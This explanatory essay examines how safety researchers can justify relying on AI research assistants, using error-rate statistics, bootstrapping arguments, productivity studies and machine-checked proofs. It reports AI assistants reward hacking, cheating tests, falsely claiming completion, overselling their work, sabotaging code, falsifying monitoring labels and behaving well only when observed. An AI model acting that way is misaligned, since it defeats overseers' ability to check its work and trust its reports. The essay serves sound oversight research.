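# Bootstrapping justified trust in AI assistants used for safety research

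## The problem of relying on an untested research assistant

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In alignment research, a large part of the field, researchers look for ways to make a system pursue the aims its developers intend and to find out whether it does. Safety researchers now share their work with research assistants, AI systems that do part of a researcher's job, from answering one question to running a whole project. The researchers have to decide how far to act on an assistant's output, often before anyone has measured how reliable it is at the task.

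In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a system card, a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. In it, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure for evaluating Opus 4.6 itself. They also had it analyse results and fix problems, under time pressure. Evaluation infrastructure is the code that gives a model its test tasks, records what it does and calculates a score. Faults in this code can be hard to see. For example, if a script counts a crashed run as a failed attempt, the model appears less capable of something dangerous than it is, and the score alone doesn't show the error.

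Anthropic reported no tampering, but it named the risk that a misaligned model could influence the instruments used to measure it. It judged the risk insignificant because models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is slightly weakened because some of the evidence behind it may have been processed by code the model had helped to repair. Anthropic also used outside testers and studied the model's internals, so its argument was not wholly circular. It still warned that teams in a hurry "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card, quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, whose main concerns included how much of the evaluation Opus 4.6 and other Claude models had done.

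### What assistants do now

The Opus 4.6 case was less unusual than it may sound. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude was by then writing almost all the research code. At the beginning of 2025, people wrote most of it by hand.

Some of the work is oversight, which means watching or grading other models. Anthropic's main measure of a model's alignment is an automated audit, which Leike calls very imperfect but the best available. One model, the auditor, receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model under test could prevent by harming people, and tries to get that model to misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. Claude also does most of the transcript reading that researchers used to do.

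Anthropic used several interpretability tools to study what goes on inside Opus 4.6, including activation oracles. These are language models trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's internal activity. A researcher might ask one whether the model under study has noticed that it is being tested. The oracle answers fluently, but the researcher can't tell from the answer alone whether it describes the internal activity or is merely plausible.

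Code review means looking for faults in code that a person or another assistant wrote, and debugging the Opus 4.6 evaluations was close to that. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that attendance had dropped as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and that one team had stopped holding sessions. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

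### From a 2022 proposal to the plans of 2026

Leike had suggested something like this in 2022, while at OpenAI. He argued that people might never solve the whole alignment problem on their own, but they could aim for a "minimal viable product", an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. It could work faster than the best human experts and try many ideas in parallel, without needing to be smarter than them. People could then pick out the good ideas, since evaluating ideas is often easier than coming up with them.

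That last step drew the sharpest criticism in the online discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*. One commenter objected that a search for proposals that look good to a reviewer is also a search for proposals that fool the reviewer. Another illustrated the worry with invented numbers. If 2^200 possible texts look like promising alignment proposals and only 2^100 of those are correct, a system that picks among them at random is right with probability 2^−100, which is effectively never. It needs another 100 bits of selection for correctness, enough to halve the field 100 times, and selecting harder for texts that look promising cannot supply them.

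An opponent replied that the argument applies equally to human authors, who do sometimes write sound proposals. This seems right, but colleagues partly understand the process behind a person's proposal and have reason to think it honest. Nobody yet has such knowledge of a new assistant. Leike conceded that unaided people would probably not be able to tell all the good proposals from the bad. He hoped that people with AI help would be better at judging proposals than at inventing them. OpenAI took up the same idea in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) and proposed to learn how AI-assisted evaluation works by building the assistants.

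OpenAI turned the proposal into a research programme the following year. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, with a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured to date and a four-year deadline. The goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI planned to train it using AI systems that helped evaluate other AI systems, and to validate it by automatically searching for problematic behaviour and internals. It would then test the whole process by training misaligned models and confirming that its techniques caught the worst of them. The team later broke up, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

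OpenAI kept this aim after the team was gone. In September 2026 it said that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote of building that researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem". Anthropic is moving in the same direction, and in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) it announced further study of automating alignment post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's conduct, on production-grade models. It added that its evaluations were only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that it had not tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

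### Reliance and justified trust

Relying on an assistant means acting on its output without redoing the work. A researcher relies on an assistant when they merge its code after a glance or quote its summary of a thousand transcripts. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with machines, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Either can occur without the other. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a researcher on a deadline may rely on an assistant they have doubts about.

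People rely on automation both too much and too little, which Lee and See called misuse and disuse. Their example of misuse was the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They saw disuse in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Misuse often comes from overtrust, or trusting a machine beyond its capabilities, and disuse often comes from distrust, or trusting it too little. Appropriate reliance depends on calibration, the match between trust and real capability, and on specificity, since a machine can be good at one function and poor at another.

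According to Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), developers doing safety research face "enormous opportunity costs" if they cannot trust their best tools, and if they trust misaligned tools, those tools may sabotage the work in ways that nobody notices or can undo. The first harm is easy to underrate. In an informal poll that Leike mentions, from around November 2025, managers on alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their headcount to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. The second harm is more difficult to estimate, because its worst form is a dangerous model that its developers have declared safe.

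Justified trust is reliance backed by evidence that fits the task, the stakes and the ways the assistant might fail. A hundred good plotting scripts are little evidence that the same assistant can judge whether an experiment was worth running. The evidence also has to consist of validated successes, which are outputs that a check independent of the assistant has confirmed as correct. Suppose an assistant reports that it has repaired a scoring script, and every test passes. If the assistant wrote the tests, the repair is an unvalidated success. A researcher could validate it by scoring fifty transcripts by hand and getting the same results as the script, at least for transcripts like those fifty.

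### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

How much validation is possible depends on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses Leike's 2024 distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for a specified experiment, have clear criteria for success that experts agree on. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a research paper implies, have no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

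The trouble starts with hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Not all fuzzy tasks are like this. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people recognise buses reliably and can correct a machine that does not. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how much an experiment on a model organism, a model deliberately given a known flaw so that researchers can study it, reveals about whether a different, more capable model is secretly pursuing aims of its own. Someone has to make that judgement, and no later measurement may arrive in time to correct it. The final product of much safety research, an overall safety assessment, is also hard to supervise. It combines many findings into a judgement of how likely a model is to be safe to deploy.

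Leike concedes that his team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. This does not worry him much, because several areas of alignment research already have usable measures of progress, and decisions that depend on research taste take up only a small fraction of his team's time. A reader of his essay objected that fuzzy judgement cannot be separated from the rest of the work and inspected on its own. An assistant that writes an evaluation also decides what to plot and which odd results to mention. Bowkis and colleagues make much the same point about automated red teaming, in which one model attacks another to find its weaknesses. The assistant chooses which behaviours to look for and how to interpret each transcript. The objection is a good one, because the time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance, and testing the code will not catch a badly chosen question.

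### Honest error, reward hacking and sabotage

An assistant can also go wrong for different reasons, and the reason affects which evidence is worth having.

Honest error is the familiar kind of failure, in which the assistant gets something wrong without exploiting how its work is scored or working against its users. Its mistakes need not resemble the ones humans make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an assistant that builds a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of hidden aims, and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The model under test can read the file name and learn that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer might not think to check for it.

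Reward hacking is raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which copies of Claude looked for better ways for a strong model to learn from a weak "teacher" model. One copy found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On a coding task, where the model was supposed to predict whether a program was correct, another solution ran the program against some tests and read off the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified both. Such behaviour is more frequent when the task is hard. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

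A milder form of this problem appears in everyday use. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes assistants that oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to be done, mostly on larger and harder tasks. He has suggested that this happens because training penalises a model for pointing out flaws in its own work.

Sabotage means deliberately and covertly doing a task badly or corrupting its result. In mid-2026 Anthropic published case studies of frontier models from several developers, including some that sabotaged code and falsified the labels used for monitoring AI.

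Misreading, reward hacking and sabotage can all produce the same wrong answer. An assistant that marks a dangerous transcript as harmless may have misread it, may have learned in training that graders usually agree with "harmless", or may be protecting the model in the transcript. A sample of past work gives a fair estimate of how often an assistant misreads, provided the new transcripts resemble the old ones. It is a worse guide to reward hacking, which is most common where checking is weakest, and it could miss sabotage completely if the assistant behaves well whenever a task looks like a test.

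### Checking one assistant with another

The safest way to check an assistant's work is to redo it, but that takes the labour the assistant was supposed to save. OpenAI's researchers get 3.1 days of agent work for each day of their own, so they could redo less than a third of it even if they matched the agents' speed and did nothing else. Reading the output takes less work but requires skill that people may come to lack as the research gets more complicated. Anthropic expects that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them.

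So researchers give the checking to another assistant. How much this helps depends on the checker's catch rate, the probability that it detects an error when there is one. Suppose the first assistant makes a serious error in 10 of every 100 tasks. A checker with a 90% catch rate misses one of them. If the checker was trained similarly and has the same blind spots, its catch rate on these errors might be 40%, and it would miss six. The worse checker also raises fewer alarms, which misleadingly makes the work look better. To know which checker they have, researchers need a validated record of its performance, which is the same thing they lacked for the first assistant.

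OpenAI already relies on an AI classifier for its finding that its agents succeed more often than they used to, though the classifier judged only tasks where it could find a ground-truth outcome. Reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts is a partial solution, because it can expose a bad intention that doesn't show in the finished work. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing", partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing any.

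Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) calls relying on AI for safety research a chicken-and-egg problem. It quotes Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, who argues that AI systems capable enough to help much with safety could also do great harm, so developers would need to achieve a good deal of alignment before they could safely use these systems to achieve more. The alignment researchers Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is ready to do safety research independently, and no agreement on what would count as "good enough".

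Using a third assistant to check the second doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to check the third. The chain of checks must eventually rest on a result that would hold even if every assistant in it were careless or dishonest, such as a flaw that researchers planted themselves or a score they recomputed by hand. Researchers can get such results fairly easily for tasks with clear right answers, but nobody has one for the judgement that a new model is safe.

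## What a record of successes can and cannot show

The most natural reason to rely on an assistant is that it has done the same kind of work well before. How much this proves depends on how many tasks the record covers, how well researchers checked them, and how closely the next task resembles them. The arithmetic is simplest when the tasks are independent and the checking is perfect. Real records fall short of this ideal in several ways, but researchers can allow for most of them, at least roughly.

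### A clean record in the best case

Suppose an assistant has the same small probability p of making an error on every task, errors are independent across tasks, and researchers detect every error. The probability that it completes n tasks without an error is then (1 − p)^n. Researchers usually rule out any value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After n tasks with no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

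A record of 300 tasks without an error supports the claim that an assistant's error rate is below 1%. An assistant that erred on exactly 1% of tasks would complete 300 without a mistake only about one time in twenty. Supporting an error rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free tasks. These figures assume a record with no errors. With a single error in 300 tasks, the record only supports a rate below about 1.6%. Whether 1% is low enough depends on the job. An assistant that sorts 100,000 transcripts with an error rate just under 1% could misclassify nearly a thousand of them.

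A clean record is also weaker evidence about the future than people tend to expect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what failure-free running shows about software whose failure could be catastrophic, such as software in aircraft and nuclear plants. They assumed that failures come at random, at a constant rate that the observer knows nothing about beforehand. If the software has already run for a time t0 without failing, the probability that it will survive a further time t is t0/(t0 + t), so it has only an even chance of running for as long again without failing. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours from critical systems in civil aircraft. An observer with no other evidence would have to see the software run without failing for a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, to expect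 even a median of another billion hours before the first failure.

The result carries over from hours to tasks. If an observer starts out treating every error rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after n clean tasks the probability that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 300 clean tasks, the probability is 99.7% that the next task will be clean, about 50% that the next 300 all will be, and about 9% that the next 3,000 all will be. This is consistent with the rule of three, because an assistant with an error rate of only 0.23% would have about an even chance of making at least one error in 300 tasks. A researcher who wants one more plotting script can be fairly confident that it will be correct. A team that feeds 3,000 outputs into a single conclusion, which one bad output could overturn, should expect at least one error.

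Observers are rarely completely ignorant, and Littlewood and Strigini's general formula allows for prior beliefs. But they found that for very demanding targets, an observer's confidence must come almost entirely from those beliefs. In their example, an observer who can test for only a thousand hours, and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, must essentially believe that before testing starts. With a new assistant, observers have no source for such a belief.

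### Errors that the check misses

Real checks miss some errors, so an error appears in the record only if the assistant makes it and the check catches it. If the assistant makes an error on a given task with probability p and the check catches a fraction c of errors, this happens with probability p × c. A clean record over n tasks therefore limits p × c, not p alone. Given c, the upper bound on p is 3/(n × c) rather than 3/n.

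Suppose a researcher reviews 300 pieces of an assistant's code and finds nothing wrong, but the reviews would catch only one error in five. The upper bound on the error rate is then 5%, rather than the 1% it would be if the reviews caught every error. An assistant with a 5% error rate would have made about 15 errors in those 300 pieces. The researcher would expect to catch three of them, and would catch none about one time in twenty. If the reviews could not catch any errors, no number of clean reviews would put a bound on the error rate.

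The catch rate also varies between kinds of error. Running a script reveals almost every fault that makes it crash, but few that produce a plausible wrong number, such as a bad scoring rule. If the catch rate is 0.9 for crashes and 0.05 for bad scoring rules, the same 300 clean checks give an upper bound of about 1.1% on the rate of crashes and 20% on the rate of bad scoring rules. A single overall figure would hide this difference, and errors that produce plausible results are usually the more dangerous kind in safety research.

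Researchers can estimate a catch rate by planting errors and counting how many the check finds. Without such an estimate, adding more tasks to the record doesn't help much. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar view in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which revisited their earlier paper. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests practical, so the main doubt was now about other things, such as whether engineers could trust the test harness and the "oracle", the part of a test that decides whether an output is correct. They also complained that other writers had credited them with fixed numerical limits on what testing could establish. They had proposed none, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. The limit for assistants depends on these things too. When a computer checks a mathematical proof line by line, the catch rate for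 invalid steps is close to 1, so a record of successes can be strong evidence. Nobody knows the catch rate for interpretations of an ambiguous experiment.

### Errors that come in clusters

The rule of three assumes that each task is independent evidence, but an assistant's errors often share a cause. For example, an assistant that misunderstands a data field may make the same mistake in every script that uses that field. If it understands the field, none of those scripts will contain the mistake, and a researcher who checks them all has in effect checked one thing many times.

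As a rough correction for correlated outcomes, statisticians treat n outcomes as carrying about as much information about the average as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between every pair. With 300 tasks and a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size is about 19. Nineteen independent tasks with no failures would give an upper bound of about 15% on the failure rate, compared with 1% for 300 independent tasks.

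These figures are approximate because the formula describes how precisely a sample measures an average, which isn't quite the same as how surprising a run without errors would be. The true bound depends on how the errors cluster. If all 300 tasks share an error rate that varies smoothly from one batch of work to another, the same correlation gives a bound nearer 6%. If some batches are flawless and the rest are bad, the bound can be well above 15%. Even so, adding more tasks of the same sort eventually helps very little. The effective sample in this formula never exceeds 1/r, which is 20 when r is 0.05, so ten thousand tasks would provide barely more evidence than 300.

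Varying the tasks helps much more than adding more of them. Suppose the 300 tasks come from 30 unrelated projects, ten from each, and errors are correlated only within a project. With the same r, the effective sample size is about 207. A researcher with a week to check an assistant's work would therefore usually do better checking a few outputs from each of many projects than every output from one.

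### Harder or unfamiliar tasks

The tasks in a record also have to resemble the work that comes next. Littlewood and Strigini required software test cases to be statistically representative of the inputs the program would receive in use. They noted that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another. They also cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Testing under ordinary conditions is unlikely to find such faults, but a change in how people use the software can make the conditions that trigger them common.

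Research assistants tend to build their records on easy tasks, which are more common and which people sensibly delegate first. Suppose an assistant has 300 clean tasks, of which 290 were short scripts and ten were complete experiments. The upper bound on its overall error rate is 1%, but the bound for experiments alone is 26%. If half of its future work is experiments, its overall error rate could be as high as 13% and still be consistent with the record.

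Difficulty can also weaken the checks. A longer task gives the assistant more chances to go wrong, and its result is usually harder to assess. In the corrected bound, both n and c are then smaller. Ten experiments checked with a catch rate of 0.2 place no useful limit on the error rate, because an assistant that got all ten wrong would still escape detection about one time in ten. Researchers need a separate record for each kind of work that matters, and on fuzzy tasks they may never get a long one.

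### Good behaviour under observation

The calculations so far treat errors as accidents. They break down if an assistant might deliberately behave well while researchers are checking and badly when they aren't. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what happens then. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds that an assistant is deceptive, after some piece of evidence, are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio:

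(probability of the evidence if the assistant is deceptive) ÷ (probability of the evidence if it is honest)

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant is deceptive (odds of 1 to 9), and the assistant then succeeds on 1,000 checked tasks. An honest assistant of sufficient ability would have succeeded on all of them. So would a deceptive one that knew about the checks, since failing would have given it away. The successes have probability 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of deception stays at 10%, however many more such successes follow.

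In some circumstances, a perfect record should even raise suspicion slightly. An honest assistant that slips on average once in 1,000 tasks has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 without a slip. If a deceptive assistant took special care never to slip, a flawless record would raise the probability of deception to about 23%. There is no particular reason to think that deceptive assistants are more careful than honest ones, so this is not a practical way to detect them. But it shows that the number of successes matters less than the difference in how likely honest and deceptive assistants are to produce them.

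Researchers have less reason to suspect an assistant of deception when it does something that a deceptive assistant would be less likely to do than an honest one. Suppose an honest assistant always passes a certain test and a deceptive one passes half the time. One pass lowers the probability that the assistant is deceptive from 10% to about 5%. Passes on five such tests lower it to about 0.35%, if a deceptive assistant's results on the tests are independent. Running one test five times doesn't have this effect, because an assistant that recognises the test once will probably recognise it again.

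Several kinds of observation could distinguish a trustworthy assistant from one that behaves well only when it expects to be checked. Researchers can redo a random sample of tasks that the assistant had reason to think nobody would check. They can give it what looks like a safe opportunity for sabotage and see whether it takes it. They can look for signs of deception in its internal activity, using methods that have already detected known deception in model organisms. Or they can show that it can't tell checked tasks from unchecked ones. If it can't, its record is again a fair sample of its conduct, and the rule of three applies to sabotage as it does to accidents.

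Even then, 300 clean audits would be only weak evidence that an assistant is not waiting for an opportunity that comes once in 10,000 tasks. The more basic difficulty is estimating how often a deceptive assistant would pass each test. The worked example assumed a pass rate of one half. If the true rate is 99%, five passes reduce the probability that the assistant is deceptive only from 10% to about 9.6%.

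### The driver and the fuel gauge

Researchers who lack an independent check may be tempted to let the assistant confirm its own work. Philosophers call a very similar move bootstrapping. Jonathan Vogel's *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000) describes a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her fuel gauge although she has never had evidence that it works. When the gauge reads "full", she believes on that basis that the tank is full. She then notes that the gauge read "full" and the tank was full. She repeats this at many fuel levels and concludes that the gauge is reliable, since by her count it has been right every time.

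Almost everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about the gauge, but it is hard to say where she went wrong. Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief amounts to knowledge when a reliable process has produced it. If the gauge works, Roxanne's beliefs about the tank come from a reliable process, and so do her beliefs about what the gauge reads. She combines the two by simple logic and generalises from many cases by ordinary induction. On the reliabilist account, she therefore seems to have knowledge at every step, and so to end up knowing that the gauge is reliable. In *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002), Stewart Cohen argued that the same problem affects any theory, reliabilist or not, on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable.

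One reply is to reject such theories and require a reason to trust a source before using it. This prevents Roxanne from relying on even her first reading, but it could also prevent everyone else from relying on any source. The reason has to come from another source, which then needs a reason of its own, and people who want to justify trust in their eyesight will eventually have to use their eyes.

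James Van Cleve argued that we should accept bootstrapping, though it is uncomfortable, because scepticism follows if we refuse to let people learn about a source's reliability by using it. Michael Bergmann made this easier to accept by distinguishing two cases. Relying on a source to support itself may be harmless when nobody has reason to doubt it, but it is useless for someone who already does. That seems right, and it means safety researchers cannot use bootstrapping to justify trust in an assistant, because its reliability is already in doubt.

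Michael Titelbaum and Jonathan Weisberg, in separate 2010 papers, blamed the procedure itself. Titelbaum called it a "no-lose" investigation because Roxanne's method could only support the gauge. If the needle had stuck at "full", she would still have recorded a perfect score. By Bayes' rule, since a working gauge and a broken one would both have given her a flawless record, that record should not change her confidence that the gauge works.

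The equivalent in research can look respectable. An assistant sorts 1,000 transcripts into harmful and harmless. To measure the accuracy of the labels, a researcher asks the same assistant to check them against the transcripts. It agrees with all 1,000, and the researcher reports an accuracy of 100%. Other versions are harder to notice, such as when an assistant writes the answer key for an evaluation that it then takes.

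Asking an assistant to label the same transcripts twice is slightly more informative than asking once, because the assistant might contradict itself. If the two passes disagree on 8% of transcripts, at least one label must be wrong in each of those cases, so the average error rate across the passes is at least 4%. But agreement between the passes doesn't put an upper limit on the error rate, because an assistant that consistently mistakes sarcasm for sincerity will make the same mistake both times.

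Independent calibration can reveal the assistant's errors. Roxanne could empty the tank, pour in a measured 20 litres and see where the needle stops. The researcher could have two people label 100 of the transcripts without seeing the assistant's answers. Suppose 94 labels match, and in the other six cases the assistant marked a harmful transcript as harmless. The researcher now has an estimate of the error rate and knows which way the errors lean. The direction matters more than the rate if the goal was to find harmful conduct. The human labels are fallible too, and nobody can calibrate everything at once, but the labels still help because the people's errors don't depend on the assistant's. The calibration holds only for the range it covers, so a gauge that is accurate at 20 litres may still stick near empty.

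Everyday practice falls short of this standard. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 written accounts by scientists, each describing one programming task done with an AI tool and how the scientist judged the result. Just over half of the accounts mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. The scientists also rated their confidence in their evaluation of the output. These ratings were not reliably associated with the checks they reported, and were more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and their own ability to do the task. The accounts cover only what people remembered and chose to write down, so they may understate the checking. But if people's confidence in a check comes partly from their confidence in the tool, a researcher who says "I checked it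 and I'm sure" may be partly restating their trust in the tool.

### Success that people only feel

Researchers often decide to rely on an assistant because of an overall impression that it has been helping, without consulting a written record. A randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests that such impressions can be far from the truth (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

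Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. AI had increased the time they needed by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%.

The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. They also logged the actual times themselves, task by task. But they were wrong about how AI affected their speed, perhaps because nobody does the same task both with and without it and so nobody sees the difference directly. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the output. Some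 said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster.

Becker and colleagues warned against generalising the slowdown beyond people who knew their projects so well and the tools of early 2025. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, compares this result with a field experiment involving 4,867 developers at three organisations, in which AI raised the number of tasks completed per week by 26%. The two measures differ because developers can complete more tasks by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

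METR's follow-up points towards a speedup. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten people from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the problem. METR thought developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026, but that the experiment was very weak evidence of how much.

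Broader evidence of real gains had appeared by late 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimated speedup.

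So the trial no longer shows that AI slows programmers down. Its other finding, that experienced people could be wrong about whether a tool helped them at all, doesn't depend on the tools of 2025, and METR has continued to treat self-reports with caution. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI had made them three times as fast, while median estimates of how much it had increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of at least ten times on two or more measures. It could see public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

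People may feel productive for reasons that have little to do with correctness. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 scientists who write code. The strongest predictor of how productive AI made them feel was the number of lines of generated code they usually accepted at once. Scientists who made little use of testing, code review and version control also tended to feel more productive. The survey didn't measure code quality, so it can't show that these scientists were mistaken, but it suggests that some of them were judging success by the amount of code they got.

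*We Ran a Research Sprint with AI. The AI Worked* (Sankaran and Banerjee, November 2026) reports a small study of the same problem in AI research teams. Twelve applied AI researchers at Microsoft, in three teams of four, had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper and could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot. A silent observer sat with each team and noted whether the team accepted, modified or rejected the AI's output. Of the 33 logged interactions, one ended with the team accepting the output unchanged and five with the team modifying it. The other 27 had no recorded outcome. In the surveys and closing discussion, all three teams said that the AI produced material faster than they could take it in, and two described themselves as having "plowed ahead instead of vetting".

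The paper's full title goes on to say that the research didn't work, which is more than the study can support. Nobody scored the quality of the teams' papers, and there was no comparison group without AI, so the tight deadline alone might have produced the same haste. The 27 blanks don't show that the teams failed to evaluate those outputs, since people may have judged them privately or the observers may have been too busy to write the decision down. Either way, an output that may not have been checked can't count towards n in a record of validated successes. About half an hour into the session, one team decided not to use AI to design its experiment. Sankaran and Banerjee thought a wrong output at that stage would be impossible to recover from.

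## Giving the assistant work whose results can be checked

A researcher without a good record of an assistant's past work can still divide a project into parts and give the assistant those whose results a proof checker, a program run or a hidden test set can confirm or reject. If the check is good enough, the assistant's care and honesty hardly matter, because bad work won't pass. The researcher then has to trust the check instead of the assistant, but the check is usually simpler and stays the same from one task to the next.

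Suppose a team wants to know whether a new way of training a model makes it less deceptive. An assistant could write the scoring script, and the team could run it on transcripts whose correct scores they already know. The assistant could also invent the training method, and the team could test the trained model on questions the assistant has never seen. If the analysis relies on a theorem, a computer could check the proof. But these checks wouldn't show whether the questions measure deception, or whether the method would work on a much more capable model.

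### Proofs that a computer can check

The strongest check is formal proof. The assistant writes a mathematical argument in a language such as Lean or Rocq, and a program called a proof checker verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this work suits language models well, because the checker rejects any nonsense a model produces and the model has to try again. The checker is itself a small, verified program, so a researcher can accept a proof from an assistant they don't trust at all.

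Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. People can believe the result without reading the proof if they trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement means what Fermat meant, which is easy because the statement is so short.

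Software is harder, since people rarely agree on a short statement of what a program should do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, all from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. The project with Theorem converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements that no input would cause a crash, and Claude then proved them.

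The proofs came to about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OpenNET (2026), a Russian software news site, reported that a program of 18,000 machine instructions typically took 600,000 lines, and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Fuzzing runs a program and tests only the inputs it tries, whereas the proofs cover all of the more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of up to 64 megabytes, the limit in this project.

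The guarantees are still narrower than "123 verified libraries" might suggest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the conditions. The proofs cover only 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library, and not everything the libraries can do. They assume a mathematical model of a Linux system on a RISC-V processor. They establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, so a library that does this but returns the wrong answer would still pass.

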